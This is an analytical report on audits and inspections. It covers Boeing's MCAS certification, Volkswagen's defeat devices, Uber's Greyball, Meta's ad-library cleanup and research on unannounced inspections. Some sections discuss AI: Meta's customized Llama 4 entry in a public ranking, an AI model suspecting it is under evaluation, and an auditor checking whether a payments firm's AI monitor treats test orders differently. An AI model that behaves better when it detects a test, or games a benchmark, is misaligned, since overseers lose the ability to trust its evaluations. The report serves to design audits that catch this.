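Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing decided to use MCAS at low speed too. Air flowing slowly over the tail exerts less force, so the stabilizer had to move further to have the same effect. The figures below come from KNKT and the Department of Justice, except the times in the last row, which are calculated from the stabilizer's speed under MCAS, 0.27 degrees per second. Mach 1 is the speed of sound.

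| | Original design | Certified design |
|---|---|---|
| Largest nose-down movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° at low speed, 0.65° at high speed |
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Time to reach the limit | about 2 seconds | about 9 seconds at low speed |

The new range covered nearly all of the aircraft's speeds, including those around takeoff and landing. The last row matters because pilots were assumed to respond in four seconds. The original MCAS would have reached its limit and stopped before then, whereas the certified version would have moved the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees and continued moving it. The stabilizer could travel only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full activations without correction were enough to move it all the way.

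Boeing reviewed the hazard rating and left it at "major". Its engineers reasoned that high speed was the more dangerous case, and the limit there had barely changed. They also discussed MCAS acting several times in a row, but judged this no worse than a single activation because they assumed the pilots would fully undo each one.

It is unclear how thoroughly Boeing tested the new limit. KNKT reports in one place that Boeing tried a full low-speed activation in the simulator and rated it minor, but writes elsewhere that Boeing never simulated the 2.5-degree movement. Either way, Boeing did not test repeated activations together with the other alarms from a broken sensor, which is what the Lion Air pilots faced.

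Boeing analyzed failures for Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

### Who at the FAA knew, and what pilots learned

In June 2015, Boeing employees told the FAA's training group that MCAS could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time. One of them was Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, who appears in the statement of facts as "Boeing Employee-1". When Boeing later widened the range of conditions in which MCAS could act, it told the FAA's airworthiness staff but not the training group.

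According to KNKT, Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the change and updated one description of the system, but it did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment. Even on the airworthiness side, the FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore have missed the change.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep pilot training short. It wanted the FAA to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot who already flew the 737 NG could finish in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" generally meant sessions in a full flight simulator, which cost airlines far more. In December 2014 Forkner wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, colleagues would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

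The Department of Justice gives this sequence of events:

- On August 16, 2016, the training group provisionally approved Level B. Forkner noted that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane".
- On November 15 he saw MCAS act at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them.
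- On November 22 he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, on the ground that it acted outside normal flight.
- On January 17, 2017, he reminded the FAA to make the deletion.
- On July 5 the FAA published the report, which required Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

The training group approved Level B training five months after Boeing had decided to strengthen MCAS. The approval was already out of date because it relied on a briefing from the year before.

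The flight manuals did not describe MCAS either. Boeing had been proposing since March 2016 to leave it out, arguing that it worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement. The FAA agreed, but KNKT found no formal record of the reasons in the minutes of their meetings.

### The two flights

On the Lion Air aircraft, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees higher than the right one. The crew of the previous flight, the evening before the crash, had the same fault. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to find the remedy, which was to cut power to the stabilizer's electric motor. They landed safely, but their report left out important details. The next crew did not find the remedy. By the end, holding the nose up took over 100 pounds of pull, when the rules allow at most 75. KNKT also found faults in the aircraft's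 repair and maintenance, so MCAS was not the only cause.

On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add the stabilizer procedure to the flight manual. By then its training group had learned how widely MCAS could act, but the MAX kept flying. Four months later, according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian report, the Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power to the stabilizer but then could not adjust it by hand. The aircraft crashed, and three days later the FAA grounded the MAX in the United States.

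Boeing then changed the software. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree and only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

### Was the FAA deceived, or did it fail to look?

Prosecutors treated the FAA as a victim. In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that Forkner and a colleague had conspired to defraud the FAA's training group by hiding MCAS's wider operating range. The agreement let Boeing avoid a trial and barred it from publicly contradicting the stated facts, so its admission is weaker evidence than a court's finding would be.

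Forkner went to trial in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that prosecutors had made him a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him of wire fraud. The verdict means the government did not prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. It does not show that the training group knew about the change, and nobody has produced evidence that the group did.

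Other investigators put more of the blame on the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the agency "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that information about the system reached disconnected groups in fragments. Its members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the main factors the staff identified included a "culture of concealment" and conflicts of interest among the people who represented the FAA inside Boeing.

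The conspiracy began in November 2016, eight months after the decision to strengthen MCAS, so it cannot explain why the hazard rating stayed at "major" or why the software relied on one sensor. If Forkner had told the training group everything, pilots would probably have learned that MCAS existed, and that might have saved the Lion Air flight. The Ethiopian crash suggests that knowing the procedure was not always enough. Someone on the airworthiness side had to reopen the hazard rating to get a second sensor into the design, and Boeing had told the airworthiness staff about the stronger MCAS.

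### The criminal case and the reform of delegation

The 2021 agreement cost Boeing more than $2.5 billion. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks this down into $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. In May 2024 the government found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud program, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

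Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge. The victims' families objected that the plea deal left out too much of the story, and they proposed a longer account (Connolly Ryan, 2024, *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*). A judge rejected the deal in December 2024. The government next agreed to drop the prosecution. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the government's request, though he made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*), so Boeing itself has never faced a criminal trial over the MAX. In September 2026 a $444.5 million fund was about to begin payments to the estates of the dead (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

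Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. Manufacturers must disclose any change in design or analysis that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA must also set milestones during certification to check whether changes have made a familiar system novel. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, so Boeing employees still act for the agency in late 2026.

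### What a duty to reassess would have required

If a company decides which of its changes are material, a rule requiring a new assessment for every material change will catch only the changes that already worry the company. Boeing could have claimed to follow such a rule in 2016, since it had reviewed the hazard rating and found no reason to alter it. Its engineers did not even regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

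The trigger therefore has to be something an outsider can measure. A fourfold increase in how far the software can move the tail would meet almost any threshold, and so would operating at a new range of speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers report every change in function as early as possible, whatever hazard rating they expect it to get.

The new assessment also has to re-examine the assumptions behind the old one. When Boeing reviewed whether the stronger MCAS was more dangerous, it wrongly assumed that pilots would react in four seconds and fully undo each activation. Testing this would have required putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with a broken sensor and all the resulting alarms, observed by someone who did not answer to the MAX program.

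Everyone who relied on the earlier description must learn of the change. To tell them, the FAA would have needed a list of its approvals and the facts behind each one. The list would have paired the Level B decision with "MCAS acts only in high-speed wind-up turns", and a change to that fact would have reopened the decision. Finally, the old approval has to lapse until the review is finished. The provisional approval of August 2016 did depend on no significant changes being made, but it stayed in force unless Boeing reported one, and Boeing could have lost the cheap training by doing so.

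The same problem could arise at Larkmoor, the invented payments firm. Suppose an auditor approves its agents when each can send up to $600 without a person's consent, and the firm later raises the limit to $2,500. The firm's statement about the model and the monitor is still true because neither has changed. But the auditor accepted the monitor's error rate because mistakes were small, and mistakes can now be larger. If reviews of AI companies start only after set events, those events need to include changes like this one.

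A surprise visit to Boeing would probably have missed the problem. Inspectors usually check whether a product matches its approved design, and the MAX did, since Boeing installed Revision E, which the FAA had certified. But the safety assessment covered a different revision. An inspector could have discovered this, with or without giving notice, by asking for the assessment and checking which revision it covered.

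An inspector on a surprise visit might by chance have been in the simulator on November 15, 2016, when MCAS acted at low speed, but might not have understood what was happening. Even Forkner needed a simulator engineer to tell him what the cause probably was. Soon afterwards, an FAA employee from the training group asked Forkner about that session, and according to the Department of Justice, he did not mention what he had seen.

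## How do organizations behave differently when they recognize a test?

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road because their software detected emissions tests. Meta and Uber learned how regulators were checking on them and changed what those regulators saw. In all three cases, an inspector could have come on any day and still got a misleading result. Nobody has shown that the Boeing 737 MAX flew differently for test pilots than for airlines.

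### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

American law limits a car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases. To check this, a laboratory runs the car on rollers through a sequence of speeds and measures the exhaust. The sequence is the same for every car, which makes the results comparable, and manufacturers know it in advance.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The case covered about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. Such software is known as a "defeat device" and is illegal under US law.

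A team at West Virginia University exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, had hired the team to measure emissions from diesel cars sold in America. Other tests had found high NOx emissions on European roads, and the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers.

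For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes: a highway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The legal limit was about 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometer.

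| | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Car B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Car C | not tested | at or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The two cars with high emissions were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Even on its cleanest route, car A emitted nearly 30 times as much as in the laboratory.

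A broken part was an unlikely explanation, because the team had scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. Engine temperature could not explain the gap either, because cold engines usually emit more NOx and only the laboratory test included a cold start. The team also drove car B almost 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady highway speed.

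Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not by themselves prove cheating. Car C also went far over the limit on the mountain road, where the engine has to work hard. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the study with raising the questions that led regulators to the software.

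The team submitted its report in May 2014. Notice of a voluntary recall followed in December 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to California's regulator that they had used a defeat device until September 3, 2015. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

A surprise laboratory test would not have sped this up, because the two cars that did so badly on the road both passed when California's laboratory tested them.

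### Road tests and later checks in Europe

European officials were preparing road tests before the scandal broke. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) described a European Commission working group in charge of adding them to the approval process for new cars. The tests began in 2017.

A later ICCT report on diesel cars built before then found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT considered a prohibited defeat device likely at those levels. This is weaker evidence than finding the software in a car, because the ICCT set the threshold itself, using test data and how it expected engines to behave.

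Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests. Car B's laboratory results had a standard deviation of 0.002 g/km over three runs. On the long highway trip, the standard deviation was 0.21 g/km around an average of 0.26, because hills, traffic and speed kept changing. A regulator who tests on the road therefore needs more runs or a wider margin before declaring that a car has failed.

Regulators also learn little from an approval test about cars that customers have been driving for years. Since September 2020, European Union law has required national authorities to check samples of cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its routine oversight.

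### The searches that Japanese regulators ran

The Ad Library is Meta's public database of the advertisements on its platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters (2025) obtained internal documents describing how the company responded.

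Meta had noticed that the regulators searched the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well it was tackling scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent advertisements. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the apparent scams from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and in the last four days of the effort they found none. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

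A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Reuters does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta had a strong motive to avoid such rules, since it estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said there was nothing misleading about removing scam advertisements from the library. He said the company also removes them from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library means fewer overall. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year, and he disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

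Stone has a point, because each deletion removed a real scam, whereas Volkswagen's cars were clean only during the test. But the regulators were using a few searches to estimate how common scams were on the whole platform. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' usual searches find 500. If Meta deleted those 500, the total would fall by only 5%, but the same searches would then find none. The drop in user reports is better evidence of a general improvement because it does not depend on the regulators' keywords, although the figure comes from Meta.

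Meta later used the tactic elsewhere. It built keyword lists for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", and its plan for dealing with regulators covered markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason for auditors to hide their questions.

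In addition to using keyword searches, Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers and developed its own AI system to scan the advertisements on Meta's platform. A wide scan is harder to prepare for than a short list of searches. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scams in advertisements had fallen by 96% after a year of stricter rules. Meta's own tests found that verification had a smaller immediate effect, reducing scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it. The two figures measure different things, and the ministry's reflects the combined effect of several changes.

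Even an accurate count for Taiwan would have missed part of the effect. Meta's experiments showed that its systems sent the blocked advertisements to users in other countries instead.

### Uber's inspectors in Portland

Inspectors in Portland, Oregon, pose as customers, hail a car and check the driver and the vehicle. When Uber began operating there in December 2014 without a permit, it used a program called Greyball to avoid them. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that the company had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and had refused 29 ride requests from inspectors in two weeks. On December 5 one inspector booked four cars within half an hour, and all four drivers canceled.

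The New York Times revealed Uber's program in March 2017. Uber said it used the program to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, such as those who wanted to harm drivers or who helped officials with secret "stings". It later said it would stop using the program against regulators. The US Department of Justice opened a criminal investigation, according to sources cited by Fortune (2017).

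Portland's inspectors gave no notice, but Uber knew which accounts were theirs. The city's auditor had warned in 2016, before the story broke, that surprise inspections stop working once companies or drivers recognize the inspector (City of Portland, *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news*, 2017).

After the revelations, the transportation bureau looked for signs that Uber or its competitor Lyft was still treating inspectors differently. It compared two sets of inspections carried out since April 2015. In one set, inspectors hailed cars through the app, so a company could have recognized their accounts and sent its best drivers. In the other, inspectors walked up to cars waiting in a lot at the airport, without using the app. Drivers failed at similar rates and for similar reasons in both sets.

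The Portland Bureau of Transportation found no evidence of Greyball after April 2015 but acknowledged that this did not prove the companies had stopped. The comparison could reveal only differences in the drivers and cars that inspectors met.

### The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a ranking

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a public ranking of AI models. Users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an "experimental" version took second place, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

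Meta customized an experimental version of Llama 4 to appeal to human voters. Its answers were longer and had more formatting and emoticons than those of the version people could download. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Meta had not hidden the difference completely, since the entry's name included the word "Experimental". When asked about it, the company said it tries out many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customized entries. But LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Yann LeCun, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the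 team used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, added the released version to the ranking and promised to revise its rules. Under the rules Arena (2026) published in April 2026, a company can enter a model shortly before its release only if the company confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model. An earlier set of rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did not require written confirmation.

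Written confirmation is only the company's word, as was much of what EY had from Wirecard. Arena has a stronger protection: it treats a score from before the release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The ranked system can still differ from the one in use, because the company may choose the standing instructions its model receives in the ranking, and a customer may run the same model with different ones.

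Fresh votes also help when a company tests many versions of a model in private and publishes only the best, even if it customized none of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized LMArena for letting a small group of companies do this. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every company could do so, capacity permitting, and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

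Equal access would make the practice fairer between companies, but the published scores would still be too high. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 15 points above its true level. New votes on that version correct the error, because the same luck is unlikely to recur.

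### When the model itself recognizes a test

People at Volkswagen, Uber and Meta decided to treat the test differently. An AI model may also recognize a test without anyone at the company having planned it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

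A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would. If it does behave better under test, its developer could be as mistaken about it as the auditor is. Interviews and internal documents exposed Meta's searches, but they might reveal nothing in this case because no employee arranged the difference. Fining the company for deception would also make little sense. The auditor would need to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work. The West Virginia team caught Volkswagen with the same kind of comparison.

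### Making a test resemble ordinary use

Giving no notice removes the date as a clue that a test is happening. This helps when an organization could otherwise recognize the test by its date, as it can with air-pollution monitors that run only on scheduled days. It does not help if the test itself looks different from ordinary use. Larkmoor, the invented payments firm, could identify its auditor's fake orders at any hour if they all came from a new account.

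The auditor could instead watch how the monitor handles real orders. Checking real use works well for cars, because every trip produces exhaust that anyone with the right equipment can measure. It works less well for Larkmoor, where most orders are honest and the auditor often can't tell which ones the monitor should have held. Fake orders have the advantage that the auditor knows whether the monitor should hold them.

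As a compromise, the auditor can send fake orders through real customers who have agreed to help, with amounts and suppliers that resemble their usual business. The auditor then sends similar orders from its own account and compares the results, much as Portland compared hailed cars with parked ones. Suppose the monitor holds 48 of 50 suspicious orders from the auditor's account, but only 30 of 50 from customers' accounts. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap.

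The difference could still have an innocent cause, because a monitor might reasonably be stricter with a new account than with one that has paid the same suppliers for years. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with customers whose accounts are as new as its own. If the monitor still holds far more of the auditor's orders, Larkmoor has to explain how its system distinguishes the auditor's accounts from other new ones.

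## Do unannounced inspections find more than announced ones?

Studies comparing inspections with and without notice in hospitals, nursing homes, restaurants and trucking have had mixed results. Some found that inspectors missed many violations when they gave notice, others found no difference, and a few found that announcing the date did some good. A surprise visit would probably not have exposed Wirecard, Boeing or Volkswagen, because none of them relied on knowing when an inspector would come, the way a restaurant with a warm refrigerator does.

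### Hospitals and nursing homes

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the first nationwide randomized trial comparing the two kinds of inspection. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received the date of a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, and expected an inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors came on those days to the 11 hospitals in the announced group, but about three months earlier to the other 12.

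Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated the hospitals on 113 indicators, producing 16,202 ratings. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of ratings on surprise visits and 96.5% on announced ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference on the standards most critical to patient safety.

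The researchers had expected shortcomings in 10% of ratings on surprise visits and 5% on announced ones. The trial rules out a gap that large, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 percentage points more shortcomings on surprise visits to 1.3 points fewer. It does not rule out a moderate effect. Announced visits found shortcomings in about 3.5% of ratings, so an extra 2.5 points would mean surprise visits found about 70% more.

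The hospitals also had little reason to hide anything, because the researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation. Surprise visits are meant to prevent preparation, but managers who expected a visit had no formal incentive to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues mention rumors that hospitals had deliberately done nothing, but could not confirm them. The result might be different if hospitals could lose their accreditation.

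In the Netherlands, inspectors visited nursing homes without notice and later returned with notice. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, conclude that the surprise visits revealed neither more risks nor different ones. Surprise visits did give inspectors a better view of residents' care, while announced visits were better for judging the home's organization. The order of the visits complicates the comparison, because a home could fix problems found on the first visit and the inspectors may have known where to look on the second.

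An Australian trial also found that notice mattered more for care than for paperwork. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, a 2017 review by Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, reports that the trial gave 20 healthcare organizations and seven general practices two days' notice instead of the usual four months to a year. More of them fell below the accreditation threshold than at their previous inspection, largely because inspectors rated their clinical care lower. The trial had no randomized comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the Danish result.

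Hinchcliff and colleagues also describe an American study of childcare centers, which compared a surprise inspection with an announced one from the previous six months. Good centers did about equally well both times. Centers that had done badly in the announced inspection did even worse in the surprise one. Chance alone would tend to produce the opposite, because a center with an unusually bad result usually does somewhat better the next time. This suggests that weak organizations use the notice to cover up their problems. An average over mostly good organizations, such as Danish public hospitals, could hide this effect.

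### Restaurants that could see the inspector coming

Los Angeles County inspects restaurants without notice, but a hotel, grocery store or food court may contain several food businesses. When an inspector checks more than one on the same day, the later ones can anticipate the visit. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compared the results for 1,913 such businesses on days when each was the only one inspected at its location with the results for the same business on days when it was one of several. The data covered 9,545 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018.

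| | Average per inspection when the inspector checked several businesses | Increase when the inspector checked only one |
|---|---|---|
| All violations | 3.59 | 7.75% |
| Critical violations | 0.76 | 12.24% |
| Major critical violations | 0.17 | 16.27% |
| Points deducted | 4.70 | 9.10% |

For major critical violations, the most serious type, the increase comes to about one extra violation in every 36 inspections.

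These figures probably understate the effect of surprise, because the first business inspected on a day with several inspections still has no warning. If the inspector checks two businesses that day, half of the inspections counted as foreseen are really surprises, and the true difference is about twice the measured one.

Another possible explanation is that an inspector with several kitchens to cover works faster and misses more. Makofske's later research in Las Vegas, *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (2024), makes this less likely. Inspectors there also found more violations in a business when they checked it first, and the difference came from problems that staff can fix quickly. A hurried inspector would presumably overlook the slow-to-fix problems too.

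The 2024 paper covers Maricopa County, Arizona, which began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The county had to schedule each call with the person in charge. Most other food businesses still got surprise visits in person, so Makofske could compare 505 establishments that had video inspections with 9,663 that did not.

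A video inspector may miss things an inspector in the room would see, which would lower the violation count even if no kitchen prepared. Makofske therefore tracked five violations that can be tested for during the call with a thermometer or a sanitizer test strip. Compared with surprise visits elsewhere in the same two weeks, video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations, relative to the level before the change. The drop vanished when surprise visits returned. Most of it had appeared at the first video call, so kitchens had not gradually learned better hygiene from the calls.

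Notice may not explain the whole 53%. The person in charge took the measurements, and might have chosen the coldest refrigerator to show.

When surprise visits resumed, the first ones found 28% more violations of all kinds than the average before the video calls began. Makofske attributes this to kitchens relaxing once they knew that nobody would come without an appointment. If so, advance notice made violations harder to find and also led to more of them. The unusual strain on hospitals and nursing homes in those years may also explain part of the rise.

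The Danish and American findings conflict less than they seem to. If surprise had the same proportional effect in Danish hospitals as in Los Angeles, shortcomings would rise from 3.5% of ratings to about 3.8%, a change too small for the Danish trial to detect. The trial does rule out an effect as large as the one in Maricopa County, which would have raised shortcomings to about 7.5%.

### What changes once inspectors arrive

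Even an unannounced inspection is no longer a surprise once the inspector arrives. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice. A team led by Michael Barnett examined whether patients fared differently during those inspections, using records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The patients were insured by Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older people.

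Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

The overall gap is small, and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. The team found no significant change in infections or in several other measures of harm, so it is unclear what the staff did differently. Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer ahead, according to Harvard Medical School.

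If Barnett is right, inspectors see slightly better care than patients usually get, even when the hospital had no warning. To learn about ordinary practice, inspectors should give more weight to the first hour of the visit and to evidence from before the visit, such as the treatment records of patients already discharged.

### Announcing the date to get better compliance

In 2010 the Salt Lake Valley Health Department in Utah randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and continued to inspect the rest by surprise. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89% and the odds of a dirty equipment violation by 81%. The surprise group showed no significant change.

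These reductions are very large, but the analysis compared each group with its own past, not directly with the other group. Staff can also wash equipment and put on clean aprons on the morning of an announced visit. The result supports announcing inspections only if the kitchens stayed clean when staff were not expecting an inspector.

Truck inspections provide better evidence on whether improvements last. Several times a year, American inspectors check far more trucks than usual for a few days. The government announces most of these campaigns months ahead and keeps the others secret. *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?* (Balthrop, 2023) compares the two types using nearly 10 million inspections from 2012 to 2016. Companies that could comply cheaply and would lose a lot by staying off the road improved their compliance before and during announced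 campaigns. The unannounced campaigns did not change compliance or how much companies avoided inspection.

Gordon (2022), in *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz*, gives figures from the same research. Announcing an equipment campaign reduced maintenance violations by 1.8% over the two months around it, while announcing a campaign on drivers' working hours reduced driver violations by 1.2% for only two weeks. The effects were small but greatest at large companies, and the largest 1% of companies drove 59% of all truck miles in 2016.

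Gordon reports that 14% to 16% of firms with a single truck avoided the announced campaigns by staying off the road. *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say* gives a figure of about 5% from an earlier version of the study, so the exact share is uncertain. The inspected trucks were also newer on average than usual, which suggests that owners had parked their old ones. The results of an announced campaign alone would therefore make trucks seem to be in better condition than they are.

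Missing trucks could also explain part of the fall in violations during the campaign. They are less likely to explain the improvement in maintenance that began at least 30 days before it, when owners had no reason to stay home.

The truck researchers favored announcing most campaigns because their aim was safer trucks, and a surprise campaign cannot make anyone replace a brake in advance. Gordon acknowledges, however, that surprise campaigns would let inspectors record more violations. Public transport companies face a similar choice. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) sets out the reasoning that uniformed ticket inspectors deter more fare dodgers, while plain-clothes inspectors catch more.

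In 2026, North American truck inspectors held an unannounced brake inspection day on April 14 and an announced campaign on May 12 to 14, according to Transport Topics (2026). During the May campaign, the price of hiring a refrigerated truck at short notice rose 33.3%. Analysts attributed the rise to the inspections and to owners parking their trucks.

### The FDA's comparison of foreign drug factories

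The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American factories without notice, but it has traditionally told foreign drug factories in advance and generally relied on them to provide an interpreter. In 2014 and 2015, it tried inspections in India without the usual long notice. These inspections revealed significant problems, but the FDA discontinued the program, according to *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*.

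Congress ordered a new pilot program in its 2022 spending bill, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff. The FDA plans about 250 inspections with no more than 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice, all in India and China. By May 2024 it had begun 142, 110 of them in the short-notice group, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress.

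The pilot's results may be hard to interpret because the FDA, for safety reasons, sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection, whereas most of its investigators used to work alone. If the announced inspections have only one investigator, the second person could explain why surprise visits find more violations.

Surprise inspections have already caused some practical problems in the pilot. In the first phase in India, investigators arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and another whose staff said it was not ready for inspection. Both times, the FDA sent the investigators to a different factory the next day.

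FDA officials told GAO that the final evaluation would take several years. The agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories anyway.

The announcement contained no results from the pilot. According to the announcement, the old system was unfair to American manufacturers, and inspectors had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad despite the advance warning. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of advance notice, because foreign and American factories may differ in many other ways.

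### Why notice matters more for some violations

Advance notice helps an organization hide a violation only if there is enough time to hide it before the inspection. Kitchen staff can throw out warm food in minutes, so even the short warning in a food court is enough. Changing how a hospital's staff identify patients could take months of training. The Danish hospitals in the announced group knew the date well in advance, but they faced no penalty, so they had little reason to start that training.

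An organization that can guess the date of an inspection has, in effect, been given notice. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports that market vendors selling a banned fish could cheat inspectors more easily when visits followed a predictable schedule. Tip-offs from the inspection agency have the same effect, and Hinchcliff and colleagues mention them as a weakness of surprise visits.

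It also matters whether preparing for the visit has a lasting effect. A truck owner who replaces a worn brake for an announced campaign still has a good brake a month later. The Maricopa kitchens got their refrigerators to the right temperature for the video call, but the violations returned. Announcing a visit makes sense if the easiest way to pass is to repair the problem properly, and if the organization cannot avoid inspection by not operating that day.

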